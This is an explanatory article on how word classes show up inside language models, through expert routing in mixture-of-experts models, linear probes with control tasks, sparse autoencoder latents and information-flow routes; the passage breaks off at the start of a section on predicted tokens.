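# Parts of speech inside language models: what expert routing and other internal paths can and cannot show

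## Background: word classes, transformer layers and expert routing

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It is not taught grammar, but researchers who look inside language models have repeatedly found traces of the classes into which linguists sort words, such as noun, verb and determiner (the traditional "parts of speech"). These traces are unusually easy to record in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several small networks, called experts, and a learned function called the router picks a few of them to process each word or punctuation mark. Researchers can log these choices to see which experts processed which words.

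In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran English sentences through six mixture-of-experts models. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model with 16 experts per layer, the two experts that received the most punctuation handled 84.5 percent of it, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from an even spread. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives short descriptions of individual experts in another model, OLMoE, and describes one late-layer expert's role as comma usage across multiple languages.

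Most commas could go to the same two experts without the model having learned what punctuation is. A comma is one character with one entry in the model's vocabulary, and a router that responded only to that entry would send every comma the same way without grouping it with the semicolon or the bracket. Commas are also very common, appear next to particular kinds of words, and are more frequent in some kinds of text than in others. Any of these facts could produce the same routing. To tell the explanations apart, we need to be clear about what a word class is and what information is available to a router.

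### Word classes and their tags

*Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines word classes by how a word relates grammatically to its neighbors and by the endings it takes. English nouns, for example, follow determiners and form plurals. The chapter uses these criteria because meaning is a poor guide to word class. "Pacing" describes an action, but it is a noun in "his pacing to and fro."

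Many researchers label text with the scheme of Universal Dependencies, an open project that began in 2014 and aims for consistent grammatical annotation across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the project's word-class labels, or tags, grew out of an earlier universal set from Google. The scheme has 17 tags, and annotators may leave some unused for a given language but may not add any. The examples below come mostly from Jurafsky and Martin.

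| Tag | Word class | Examples | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | noun | cat, algorithm, beauty | open |
| PROPN | proper noun | Regina, IBM | open |
| VERB | verb | draw, provide, go | open |
| ADJ | adjective | red, young | open |
| ADV | adverb | very, slowly | open |
| INTJ | interjection | oh, yes, hello | open |
| ADP | preposition or postposition | in, on, by | closed |
| AUX | auxiliary verb | can, may, are | closed |
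| CCONJ | coordinating conjunction | and, or, but | closed |
| SCONJ | subordinating conjunction | whether, because | closed |
| DET | determiner | a, the, this | closed |
| NUM | numeral | one, 2026 | closed |
| PART | particle | not, 's, to (before a verb) | closed |
| PRON | pronoun | she, who, I | closed |
| PUNCT | punctuation | comma, period, parentheses | other |
| SYM | symbol | $, % | other |
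| X | anything else | asdf | other |

The last column follows the grouping in Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*. Open classes keep gaining members ("iPhone", "to fax"), while closed classes, such as prepositions, are more or less fixed. Most closed-class words are function words, which have a mainly grammatical role, whereas content words like "cat" and "draw" carry most of the meaning. Function words tend to be short and very frequent. In the sample that Antoine and colleagues used, determiners made up 10 percent of the models' input, and they must have come from only a handful of different words. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to the determiner class, to the word "the", or to how common that word is.

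Universal Dependencies' *PUNCT* defines punctuation as non-alphabetical characters that delimit linguistic units in printed text. It classes $ and % as SYM instead, because readers pronounce them. Punctuation is an even more unusual class because one can recognize nearly all of it from the character alone, without looking at the sentence, which isn't possible for nouns.

Many words belong to more than one class. "Back", for example, can be an adjective ("a back seat"), a noun ("in the back"), a verb ("back the bill") or an adverb ("back then"). Jurafsky and Martin give counts for two standard English text collections, using a finer scheme of 45 tags. Only 14 to 15 percent of word types (each distinct word counted once) have more than one tag, but these words are so common that they make up 55 to 67 percent of the running text.

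Most words can be tagged correctly without context, because one tag usually dominates. A program that ignores the sentence and gives each word its most frequent tag gets about 92 percent of English newspaper text right, against about 97 percent for good taggers and for people. On ordinary text, a system thus has only about five percentage points in which to show that it knows a word's class in its sentence, beyond knowing the word itself. Anyone who finds that routes through a model match word classes well has to ask how much of the match a dictionary would have given.

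Under the rules in Universal Dependencies' *Morphology*, a word's tag depends primarily on its typical behavior. Exceptional uses do not change the tag, so "precede" stays a verb even in "He pronounced 'precede' in a funny way." Context decides the tag only for words regularly used as more than one part of speech, such as "book" in "the book" and "to book". Levshina (2023) makes a related distinction between word class and part of speech. "Play" belongs to a word class of noun-verbs, but its part of speech is either noun or verb, depending on the sentence. Studies of language models label words in sentences, so what they call "word class" is Levshina's part of speech.

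A last complication is that models read tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Universal Dependencies tags what Nivre and colleagues call syntactic words, which are sometimes smaller than written words. French "au", for example, counts as two, "à" and "le". To match tokens with tags, Antoine and colleagues gave each token the tag of the word it came from. When the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) splits "humanities" into "human" and "ities", both pieces are tagged NOUN. This rule is sensible, but it changes what a correct prediction means. The tag of "ities" can be predicted from its spelling, because it is a typical noun ending, but "human" could as easily have been an adjective or the start of "humane".

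Converting tags also loses some distinctions. The sentences came with tags from the Penn Treebank, an older English scheme, and converting them to Universal Dependencies tags produced only 15 of the 17, with AUX (auxiliaries) and SCONJ (subordinating conjunctions) missing. Most of the loss is probably because the Penn scheme has a single tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, and tags "were" as a past-tense verb even when it is an auxiliary. Findings about verbs in this sample are therefore partly about auxiliaries.

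### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different learned numbers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. A token enters the bottom layer as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The same token always starts with the same vector, whatever its word class in the sentence. Each layer then revises the vector, and the version at a given layer is the token's hidden state.

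A layer does this in two steps. First comes attention. The model compares the token's hidden state with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights, and forms a weighted sum of information from those earlier tokens. It then adds the result to the hidden state. Next, a feed-forward network takes the new vector, by itself, multiplies it by one table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. The model adds that result as well. With x for the hidden state that comes in, and leaving out a rescaling before each step:

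a = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x′ = a + FeedForward(a)

Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Jurafsky and Martin call this running sum the residual stream. The original vector for "drink" is still one of the terms in the sum many layers up, so information about which word it is can persist alongside whatever the layers add about its role.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. If the hidden state of "drink" differs between "a drink" and "to drink", the difference must have come from "a" or "to" through attention. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state contains nothing from later tokens. The hidden state of "human" in "humanities" is therefore computed without "ities". The NOUN label on "human" depends on that ending, which the model can only predict from the earlier text.

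### Choosing experts

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step but replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, called experts. Each token uses only k experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 32 layers, in each of which a token uses two of eight experts. This saves computation, because each token uses only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, or learned numbers.

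The router that makes the choice is about as simple as a learned function can be. It multiplies the vector x that reaches it by a table of weights W, which gives one score per expert:

h = W·x

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(h_N))

The k experts with the largest pᵢ process the token, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

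y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here is an invented case with four experts, k = 2, and hidden states of only two numbers (Mixtral's have 4,096). Let the rows of W be (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1), one for each expert. Suppose that a comma arrives as x = (1, 2). Expert 1 scores 0·1 + 1·2 = 2, and the other three score 0.5, 1 and −1. Softmax makes of these 0.61, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 3 win, and the output is 0.61·E₁(x) + 0.22·E₃(x). Two more tokens can go through the same router:

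| Token | Hidden state | Scores of experts 1 to 4 | Experts chosen, higher score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | (1, 2) | 2, 0.5, 1, −1 | 1, 3 |
| semicolon | (1, 1.5) | 1.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1, 3 |
| "cat" | (2, −1) | −1, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3 |

The router sends the semicolon to the same experts as the comma because their hidden states are similar. It receives only the hidden state, not a part-of-speech tag. If word class shows up in routing, it must be because tokens of the same class have hidden states that point in similar directions. A router can separate tokens by any property that makes their vectors differ in direction, such as class, spelling or subject matter. Tokens that share experts are not processed identically, since E₁ receives a different vector for the semicolon than for the comma and returns a different result.

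Designs differ in whether they apply softmax before or after choosing the experts. The formula above, which *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) also uses, applies softmax to the scores of all the experts, and the comma's two weights add up to 0.83. Mixtral picks the top two scores first and applies softmax only to those, which would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Both methods choose the same experts, because softmax never changes the order of the scores.

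### Why the load must be balanced

In most of these models, nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Antoine and colleagues describe the experts as subdivisions of one large network that make computation efficient. Some researchers use a different design, in which they train separate experts on chosen kinds of text. The router and experts start with arbitrary parameter values and learn together to predict the next token, so any division of labor must result from that training.

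Left alone, the process tends to go wrong. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more practice, becomes more useful, and so attracts still more tokens, until a few experts do nearly everything. Engineers call this expert collapse. There is a practical problem as well, which Jiang and colleagues point out: when the experts sit on different processors, a popular expert means an overloaded processor. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimizes. Gu and colleagues give the standard form:

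L = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 for the ordinary models in their experiments). With four experts and one choice per token, perfectly even use gives 4 · (4 · ¼ · ¼) = 1, so the penalty is α. If every token goes to expert 1 with full confidence, the sum is 1 and the penalty is 4α.

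The formula does not depend on what the tokens are, so an expert can fill its quota with commas or with a random mix. The quota still limits how experts can specialize. With 16 experts and two used per token, each expert receives 12.5 percent of tokens if use is even. Punctuation, at 9.7 percent of Antoine and colleagues' sample, would fit within one expert's share, but nouns, at 18 percent, would not. Class size may therefore explain some of the difference in how tightly classes cluster.

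### Paths, separated and pooled

Each layer has its own router, and a token's expert path is the list of experts it is sent to, layer by layer. In a three-layer version of the toy model, the comma's path might be [(1, 3), (2, 4), (1, 2)], the semicolon's [(1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 2)], and that of "cat" [(4, 3), (1, 2), (1, 2)]. Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 1 in the first layer and expert 1 in the third are unrelated networks. Gu and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring expert at each layer, which shortens the comma's path to 1, 2, 1. Antoine and colleagues use both the full list and the top choice.

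Even the short form allows an enormous number of paths, N raised to the power of the number of layers. The toy model has 4³ = 64. A model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers has about 10²⁹, far more than the 10¹³ or so tokens in a large training run. Gu and colleagues report that tokens gather in a small fraction of these paths, and that some of the busier ones carry mostly punctuation, personal names or function words. Even so, most tokens were close to alone on their complete paths. For an ordinary model on about seven million tokens, they measured a path entropy of 22.2 bits. Entropy rises as tokens spread over more paths, and it would be about 22.7 bits if every token had its own. Requiring two words to take exactly the same complete path is therefore usually too strict. It makes more sense to compare them at one layer, or to ask how far their paths overlap.

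Two classes are *separated*, at a layer or along a path, to the extent that their tokens go to different experts. Words are *pooled* to the extent that they share experts, whether they belong to the same class (comma and semicolon) or to different ones. In the toy model, the first layer pools the two punctuation marks and separates them from "cat", at least by first choice. The third layer pools the comma with "cat" and separates the comma from the semicolon.

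Routing can separate word classes without pooling the words within each class. If every word in the vocabulary had its own route, nouns and punctuation would be perfectly separated, but this would not show that the model treats nouns as a group. Pooling within a class is better evidence, though not conclusive, since words of one class also tend to have similar frequencies and appear in similar contexts. If "drink" takes different routes as a noun and as a verb, word identity cannot explain the difference, although the surrounding words might. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts that do not fit word classes neatly. In the same layer of OLMoE as the comma expert, another expert takes prepositions and punctuation around place names, which combines two classes with a topic, and a third takes tokens that begin with the letter b. Researchers disagree about whether routing generally depends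 on grammar or subject matter.

In a model without experts, every token goes through every component, so there are no routing choices to record. A token's "path" then means, more loosely, which attention steps and feed-forward networks contributed most to its running sum, and at what depth a property such as word class became readable in that sum. Researchers have to reconstruct this path by training probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden states, by using a sparse autoencoder to rewrite those states as a few active features, or by disabling a component and seeing what changes. Researchers also need these methods for parts of mixture-of-experts models. The attention steps in those models have no router, so an expert path leaves out the only steps where a token takes in information from its neighbors.

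## Probing hidden states for word class

Hidden states carry no labels. To find out whether word class is readable in them, researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, that takes one hidden state at a time and guesses the class of the word. They run a tagged text through the language model, save the hidden state of every word at one layer, and pair it with the word's tag. The language model itself stays fixed. From most of the sentences the probe learns a table of weights A and a list of offsets b, which turn a hidden state h into one probability per class:

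p = softmax(A·h + b)

The probe's score is the share of words in the remaining sentences for which it gives the correct class the highest probability. Training a new probe at each layer shows how well word class can be read from the hidden states at different depths. Researchers can also train such a probe on expert paths instead of hidden states.

This kind of probe is linear and has almost the same form as a router, except that it learns from the tags. If it can separate nouns from verbs in the vectors that reach a router, a router could send them to different experts, though it doesn't have to. Some researchers prefer a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe, a small neural network that can detect patterns no weighted sum can.

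### Memorized words and control tasks

Probes can easily score high on word class. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, using newspaper text labeled with 45 tags. Their linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate. But most words have one usual tag, so the probe could have identified each word from its hidden state and memorized its tag.

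To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random tag, the same one at every occurrence. "Cat" might always be tagged as a conjunction and "dog" as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

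| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it could also learn nearly any labels. It made some odd mistakes, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself created this distinction by combining separate signs of plurality and of proper nouns.

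Control tasks also change how layers compare. On real tags, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The probe was probably more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognize there. It reached 96.3 percent even on a network that mixed ELMo's word vectors using random, untrained weights. Raw accuracy by layer therefore cannot show at what depth a model works out a word's class.

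Later work on current models fits this explanation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's base form ("walk" in "walked") and for its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at nearly every depth, and selectivity stayed clearly positive. Accuracy on base forms started high and fell in the deeper layers, perhaps partly because the task is harder, since there are far more base forms than inflections.

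Selectivity does not subtract only the probe's contribution, because the control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used hidden states from a model with random weights instead of a trained one. A difference in selectivity between two models can therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognize words from each model's hidden states.

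### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of choosing a probe for its poor memory. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the tag T and the hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before one has any information about the word, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the hidden state. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but the errors of a trained probe put an upper limit on it. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so one should use the best available. On this view, it is acceptable for a probe to memorize, because learning the class of each word is part of learning a language.

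The argument by Pimentel and colleagues implies that a perfect probe would do equally well on any model, even an untrained one, if different sentences always give different hidden states. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain information about the tags that the sentence lacks, and if every sentence gives different hidden states, no information is lost. Models and layers would then differ only in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that they have no formal measure of that.

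For expert routing, a linear probe is the right tool whatever one thinks of selectivity, because it has the same limits as the router. A router can only take weighted sums of the hidden state, so at that layer it cannot use information that takes a deep network to extract.

The same framework can measure what context contributes by subtracting the information in the word alone from the estimated information in the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues did this with a multilingual version of BERT, a model that reads the context on both sides of a word. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. Knowing the word alone reduced it to 0.64 bits, and BERT's hidden state reduced it to 0.23. Context therefore added 0.41 bits, or 11 percent of the total. Compared with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, the gain was only 0.16 bits, or 4 percent. In six of the eleven languages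 tested, the estimated gain over fastText was zero or slightly negative. A true loss is impossible, so the probes must have been imperfect, but the result shows how little information context added. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that word class is not very informative to probe for.

### Why readable does not mean used

Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The weights in A belong to the probe, and the model's attention steps, feed-forward networks and routers might not respond to the same combination of numbers.

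General-purpose models often carry information they do not use. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that process both pictures and text and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the sphere's material and size and the colors of other objects, mostly with near-perfect accuracy. The question did not concern these details, but a different question might have needed them.

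*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models whose task did not, and reports similar probe scores for both.

The more telling experiments change something inside the model and watch its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but removing the directions it relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link between a closing bracket and its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, further tests indicated that the depth information helps to steer this link, so whether it counts as "used" depends partly on where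 one intervenes.

Large models show a similar gap between what a probe can detect in them and what they answer. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, though Mary is nearer to the verb. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that a probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct identified the right person in every such sentence, while the model chose the right paraphrase for only 58 percent of them. The test included only 24 of these sentences, and the probe's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best from many layers and combinations of words. Still, the model chose correctly for 96 percent of sentences like "John told Mary to leave", in which the nearer person is the right one.

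A probe can also read information from a model's hidden states long before the model uses it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed a small model, Pythia-410M, through its training. The selectivity of a probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural rose fastest at about step 300, while the model's preference for the correct verb form improved fastest at about step 1,400. A high probe score for word class likewise may not mean that the model uses that information, so researchers have also removed word-class information from models and measured the damage.

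### Rewriting hidden states as sparse features

A linear probe gives every number in the hidden state some weight, so it reveals little about how the information is organized. Word class could sit in one place or be spread over thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that tries to make this visible. It rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large stock:

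h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_M·d_M

Each direction d with its strength f is a latent. There are many times more latents than values in h, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that sets the strengths until a few active latents closely reproduce the hidden state. Training doesn't specify what each latent should stand for, so researchers look for a common property among the tokens on which it is active.

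Some latents roughly follow word class. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that are active on a large share of all tokens. Whether a token is a noun, or more broadly a content word, predicts their activity with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether it is a verb is less predictive.

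Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough study of the question in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran Llama-3-8B on GUM, a collection of English texts from many genres with 252,284 tokens and all 17 Universal Dependencies tags. They then used an existing autoencoder to convert each hidden state at layer 30, near the top of the model, from 4,096 numbers into 131,072 possible latents. When a word was split into several pieces, they used only the first, so "humanities" was represented by "human", without its noun ending.

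For each class they trained a one-against-rest probe, for example noun or not noun, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. The probes worked well for most classes and less well for rare ones such as symbols. Every probe used more than one latent. The noun probe used 10,043, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions used 645.

Bondielli and colleagues then asked how few latents could cover each word class. To measure coverage, they ranked each class's latents by their positive weight in the probe and added them in that order until 95 percent of the class's tokens activated at least one of them. Distinctiveness, in the last column below, compares how often a class's tokens activate the class's own group of latents with how often they activate any of the 17 groups. It would be 1 if the tokens activated only their own group, and about 0.06 if they activated all groups equally. The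 counts are calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix.

| Word class | Latents for 95% coverage | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.261 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.333 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.350 |
| Preposition or postposition | 16 | 0.350 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.336 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.093 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.303 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.273 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.217 |
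| Adjective | 81 | 0.305 |

The 17 groups contain 498 latents, 12 percent of which belong to more than one group. A single classifier choosing among all 17 tags did about as well with only these 498 latents as with the full set. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced all 498 with randomly chosen latents, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.24. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the chosen latents. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so a random selection gives a classifier little information, whatever those latents represent.

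The groups are far from exclusive. Mean distinctiveness was 0.27, well above chance but well below 1. The figures imply that a typical noun token activates the noun group 95 percent of the time and also activates nearly two of the other 16 groups. An interjection activates about nine others. Coverage does not count these false alarms, so a latent active on every token would cover every class by itself.

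Simple test sentences show the same pattern. Bondielli and colleagues placed 160 nouns and 20 verbs in templates such as "There is a dog" and "I walk", with and without an added adjective, adverb or punctuation mark. The group of latents for the correct word class was active for 94 percent of the words (recall), but only 19 percent of the groups that became active were correct (precision). Precision was low partly because some latents respond to whatever comes first in a sentence. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", the activity moved from "I" to the number. A classifier can still do well with such latents because it weighs how strongly many of them are active together, which is much more informative than whether some latent in the noun group is active.

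### Why closed classes look compact

Closed classes generally need fewer latents than open ones, mainly because they contain fewer different words. The number of latents is therefore poor evidence of abstraction, and Bondielli and colleagues advise against concluding from it that the model has a tidier concept of "determiner" than of "adjective". A class with only a few word forms can be covered by a few latents that each respond to one form. Four latents for coordinating conjunctions, for example, is about what one would expect if "and", "or" and "but" had one each. In the templates where the determiner was always "the", the determiner latents behaved identically in every sentence. They varied only when the determiner did.

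The method also does not show that Llama-3-8B uses these latents, as the paper acknowledges. Ranking latents by their weight in a probe can pick out the wrong ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked latents in a Gemma model by their alignment with a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Switching off 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only for the probe. A ranking that also included how active the latents were did considerably better. The word-class probes were trained directly on the activity of the latents, so the problem may be milder for them, but nobody has tested this.

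### How much context adds

The baselines are the most informative numbers in the study of Llama-3-8B. Macro F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for each class, which combine precision and recall, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer (the token's starting vector) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hidden state at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
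| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents, with a random tag per word type | 0.54 | 0.42 |

(At one point the paper's text gives a macro F1 of 0.97 for the probe on the latents. The table's 0.78 is consistent with the gap of 34 to 37 points that the same passage reports.)

A token's starting vector is the same in every sentence, so a probe that reads the embedding layer has to give every occurrence of "drink" the same tag. This probe was right 88 percent of the time. After 30 layers of attention and feed-forward networks, accuracy was 92 percent. Context thus removed a third of the errors, but the word alone accounted for about 96 percent of the final score. This agrees well with the small gains that Pimentel and colleagues measured in bits.

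The four-point gain may understate how much context can help. Probe scores dipped slightly in the last few layers, so a middle layer might have given a larger gain, and the model had not yet seen the words that follow the one being classified. The average also includes many words that are never ambiguous. A fairer test would score only words like "drink" and "back", whose class depends on the sentence.

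The latents from layer 30 did no better than the embedding layer. They may get different words right, but the totals give no sign that they contain more about a word's class than the word itself does. Latents from layer 2, where the model has had little chance to use context, gave almost the same accuracy as those from layer 30. Bondielli and colleagues also saw the noun and verb groups overlap on pairs such as "the drink" and "to drink", as one would expect if the latents respond to the word itself.

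They nevertheless conclude from the random-tag control that lexical identity plays a minor role, which goes too far. The drop from 0.88 to 0.54 shows that the probe did not simply memorize a label for each word. It benefited from the resemblance between the hidden states of words in the same class, which random labels ignore. That resemblance is evidence of pooling within classes, but it can exist without context, since the embedding vectors of nouns may already be alike. Only the comparison with the embedding layer tests whether the model distinguishes a word's class in its sentence from the word itself, and there the difference is four points.

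### Further training makes word class easier to read

Researchers can also misinterpret the result when word class becomes easier to read from a model's hidden states after a new kind of training. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) gave Llama-3-8B additional training on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. For some versions, they added copies of the sentences with nouns, verbs or adjectives replaced by related words, so that "the tired coach ran home" also appeared with "trainer" for "coach" or "hurried" for "ran". Each of these models had a control trained on the original sentences, repeated until the amount of text was equal.

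Linear probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives became more accurate in the later layers. At layer 32, accuracy rose over the original model by 1.46 percentage points when another language model had chosen the replacement words, by 1.76 when they came from a dictionary, and by 1.52 in the matched controls. No version improved at layer 4. The controls therefore show that almost all of the gain came from the additional training rather than from the replaced words. The probes had no random-tag control, so the gain could mean that the models represent grammatical roles more clearly or only that words became easier to recognize.

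The gains in probe accuracy also did not match the models' performance on text classification. Replacing all three classes at once with words from the dictionary raised probe accuracy the most, by 0.45 points over the matched controls at the last layer. On seven text-classification tasks, the models with replaced verbs had the best average in six of eight settings, though their probe scores were within 0.1 points of their controls.

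## Tracing components and depth in models without experts

A dense model, which has no experts, can still process a comma and a noun differently, because a component may add a large vector to one token's hidden state and almost nothing to another's. Researchers can measure these contributions directly. They can also look for the depth at which the model's eventual prediction becomes readable, which is a separate question.

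### Measuring what each component adds

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats a model's computation on a text as a graph. Each node is the hidden state of one token, either after a layer's attention step or after its feed-forward network. Each edge into a node is one of the vectors that the model adds together to produce that state.

To get the edges, they first take the attention step apart. It contains several heads, which are small attention mechanisms that work side by side with different learned weights. Each head collects something from the current token and from every earlier one, so the state after attention is a long sum:

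a = x + Σ αₕⱼ · fₕ(xⱼ), over all heads h and tokens j

Here αₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j, and fₕ is the head's learned transformation of that token's hidden state. The feed-forward network is not split into parts and contributes a single vector, which is one reason it usually looks more important than any one head.

Every node is now a sum, y = z₁ + … + z_m. Ferrando and Voita count a vector as important if it lies close to the total:

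closeness(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

importance(z) = closeness(z) / (sum of the closeness of all the vectors)

The bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values. In an invented case with two heads and hidden states of two numbers, the total is (4, 2), whose length is 6:

| Vector | Value | Distance from total | Closeness | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token's previous state | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
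| Head A | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Head B changed the total from (5, 1) to (4, 2), yet its importance is zero. The measure describes what a hidden state is made of, which can differ from the effect of switching the head off.

To extract a route, the procedure starts from the top hidden state of one token and keeps only the edges into it whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01. It then moves down to the nodes where those edges begin and repeats the step until it reaches the bottom of the model. The procedure needs only a single run of the model. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for a batch of 50 sentences, against 8 minutes for a method based on activation patching, in which researchers replace internal values one by one and rerun the model each time. On a task that patching studies had already mapped in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the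 routes contained largely the same heads that patching had found, along with some that are active in almost any sentence.

### Typical patterns for function words

To study word class, Ferrando and Voita used the full graph, without a threshold. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text and recorded the importance of every head and every feed-forward network for each token. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one feed-forward network, so each token had a list of 1,056 numbers. They used t-SNE to draw a flat map that places tokens with similar lists near each other, and colored the map by word class.

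Function words clustered by class. Content words mostly fell into one large cluster, where verbs were only somewhat separate from nouns. Ferrando and Voita conclude that the list of contributions identifies a function word's class rather accurately, and suggest that a content word's pattern depends on its wider context.

A t-SNE map is good at showing which points are neighbors, but the distances between its clusters mean little, and it does not give an error rate. A cluster also may not reflect a pattern shared by the whole word class. The determiner cluster, for example, could be a group of "the" next to a group of "a".

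Some of the divisions on the map have other causes. Tokens that begin a word lie apart from tokens that continue one, and the first digits of numerals lie apart from later digits. Llama 2-7B has heads in its lower layers that pass information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones, and these heads matter little for other tokens. "Human" and "ities" can therefore have quite different patterns, although both count as nouns. In one outlying cluster of punctuation, 823 of the 826 points were the first period in a text. The components added almost nothing to them in most layers, and for later tokens these periods functioned like the marker that opens a text. This was true even when the first period marked an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Later periods have a different pattern, although they are the same character and have the same tag.

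Function words may also have typical patterns because they mean little on their own. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, estimated how much information a word carries from how far it shifted a model's answers to 150 questions. They also placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's hidden states across the sentences. The less information a word carried, the more its hidden state varied with the sentence. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that in the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the preceding text is easiest to reconstruct from the hidden states of determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and hardest from those of nouns and adjectives. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) reports that function words come to indicate a document's topic in the later layers of two other models.

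The words with the most regular contribution patterns also have the most variable hidden states. Both can be true because Ferrando and Voita added up each head's importance over all the tokens it read from, so their lists show how much a head contributed but not where the information came from or what it was. "The" could depend on the same heads in every sentence and receive different information through them each time. If so, the clusters may partly reflect how much a word depends on its context, which differs between classes but is a property of words rather than of grammar.

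### The token read and the token predicted

Each position in a text involves two word classes, because the model reads one token there and predicts the next. The hidden state starts as a vector for the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one.

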